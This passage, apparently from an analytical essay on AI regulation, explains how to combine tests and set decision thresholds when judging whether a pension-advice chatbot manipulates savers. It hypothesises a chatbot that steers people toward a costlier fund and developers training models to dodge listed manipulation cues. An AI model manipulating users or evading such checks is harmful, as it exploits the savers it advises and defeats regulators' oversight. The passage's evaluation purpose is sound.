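Independence here means that among fair advisers, failing one test doesn't make failing the other more likely, and that the same is true among exploitative ones. Suppose instead that both studies recruited participants who were rushing to finish. Such people may respond to whichever text is livelier and overlook a fee that the chatbot stated clearly, so a fair adviser could fail both tests for the same reason:

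| | Exploitative advisers that fail both | Fair advisers that fail both | Combined ratio | Probability of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 48% | 4% | 12 | 75% |
| Tests with a shared weakness | 56% | 14% | 4 | 50% |

Each test is as good on its own as before, but together they are now worth no more than the valuation test alone.

Repeating one test has the same problem. If the 20% of fair advisers that fail the wording test do so because of a flaw in its design, they will fail every time. Even if repetition eventually caught every exploitative adviser, the ratio could never exceed 1/0.20 = 5, or the probability 56%. Adding the independent valuation test once raises the probability to 75%. It therefore makes sense to combine tests that go wrong for different reasons, so that a fair adviser would usually fail all of them only if each went wrong separately. The wording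 experiment can go wrong if the wording itself carries useful information. Swapping the commission between funds misses a preference that the operator trained into the chatbot. An expert panel can share the industry's habits.

Passed tests also count as evidence. Suppose the pension adviser fails the wording test but passes the valuation test, which 20% of exploitative advisers and 80% of fair ones pass. The combined ratio is then 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the probability of exploitation falls to about 16%. A critic who published only the failure would put it at 43%, so researchers should register their tests in advance and report them all.

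The inputs are uncertain as well. Researchers could estimate the ratios by building 50 exploitative advisers and 50 fair ones and testing them all. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second failed the wording test, the 95% confidence interval for that test's ratio would run from about 1.6 to 5.5. The starting odds are even easier to dispute. An operator who thinks that only one chatbot in 20 exploits savers would put the probability of exploitation at 39% after the same two independent failures.

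Proving exploitation also doesn't prove a breach of Article 5, which requires other elements, such as significant harm. A regulator who is 75% sure that the adviser exploits savers, and 60% sure that the harm is significant if it does, should be only 45% sure of both.

### Acting before harm appears, or waiting for it

Akbulut and colleagues argue for looking at the process as well as the outcome. Before release, a model's behaviour is the main thing researchers can measure reliably, and an attempt at manipulation can wrong someone even if it fails. Small harms to individuals can also add up to large harm to society. This case is stronger when outcomes come late, because a regulator who waited for retirement records would let the pension adviser sign up savers for thirty years. According to eucrim, the Commission's guidelines also stress the precautionary principle, which supports acting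 on a serious risk before the evidence is complete.

The first argument for waiting is that manipulative cues have predicted results poorly. A regulator who counted cues might restrict a clumsy chatbot and approve one that steers people smoothly with selected facts, and developers could train models to avoid the listed cues. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, also cautions that behaviour in Google DeepMind's controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Wrongly restricting an adviser also harms people, such as those who would have moved out of a bad fund on its advice, but they are hard to identify.

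Much of this disagreement comes from treating all early evidence alike. A count of suspicious sentences is weak evidence. A randomised trial provides much stronger evidence if it shows that the chatbot's wording leads savers to pay more for Fund B than they think it is worth once they are informed. Such a trial takes weeks rather than decades.

The standard should also depend on what the regulator plans to do. If a measure would prevent a loss L when the adviser is exploitative and impose a cost C when it is fair, it is worth taking when the probability of exploitation exceeds

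C / (C + L)

Suppose banning the pension chatbot would prevent £4 million of losses if it exploits savers and cost the public £6 million in lost good advice if it doesn't. A ban is then justified only if the probability of exploitation is above 60%. Making the chatbot state fees in pounds might prevent £1 million of losses if it exploits savers and cost £100,000 if it doesn't, so the probability only has to be above 9%. The two tests with a shared weakness left the regulator at 50%, which is enough for the fee rule but not for the ban. A probability of 75% would justify both. A fine needs a higher standard than this arithmetic implies, because it punishes a company for something it may not have done.

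Waiting for demonstrated harm also takes preparation. If every saver gets the chatbot on the same day, no one will be able to tell from poor pensions thirty years later what the advice caused. Before the chatbot becomes available to everyone, a regulator who prefers to wait should require the operator to launch it in stages or to keep a random group of savers without it.
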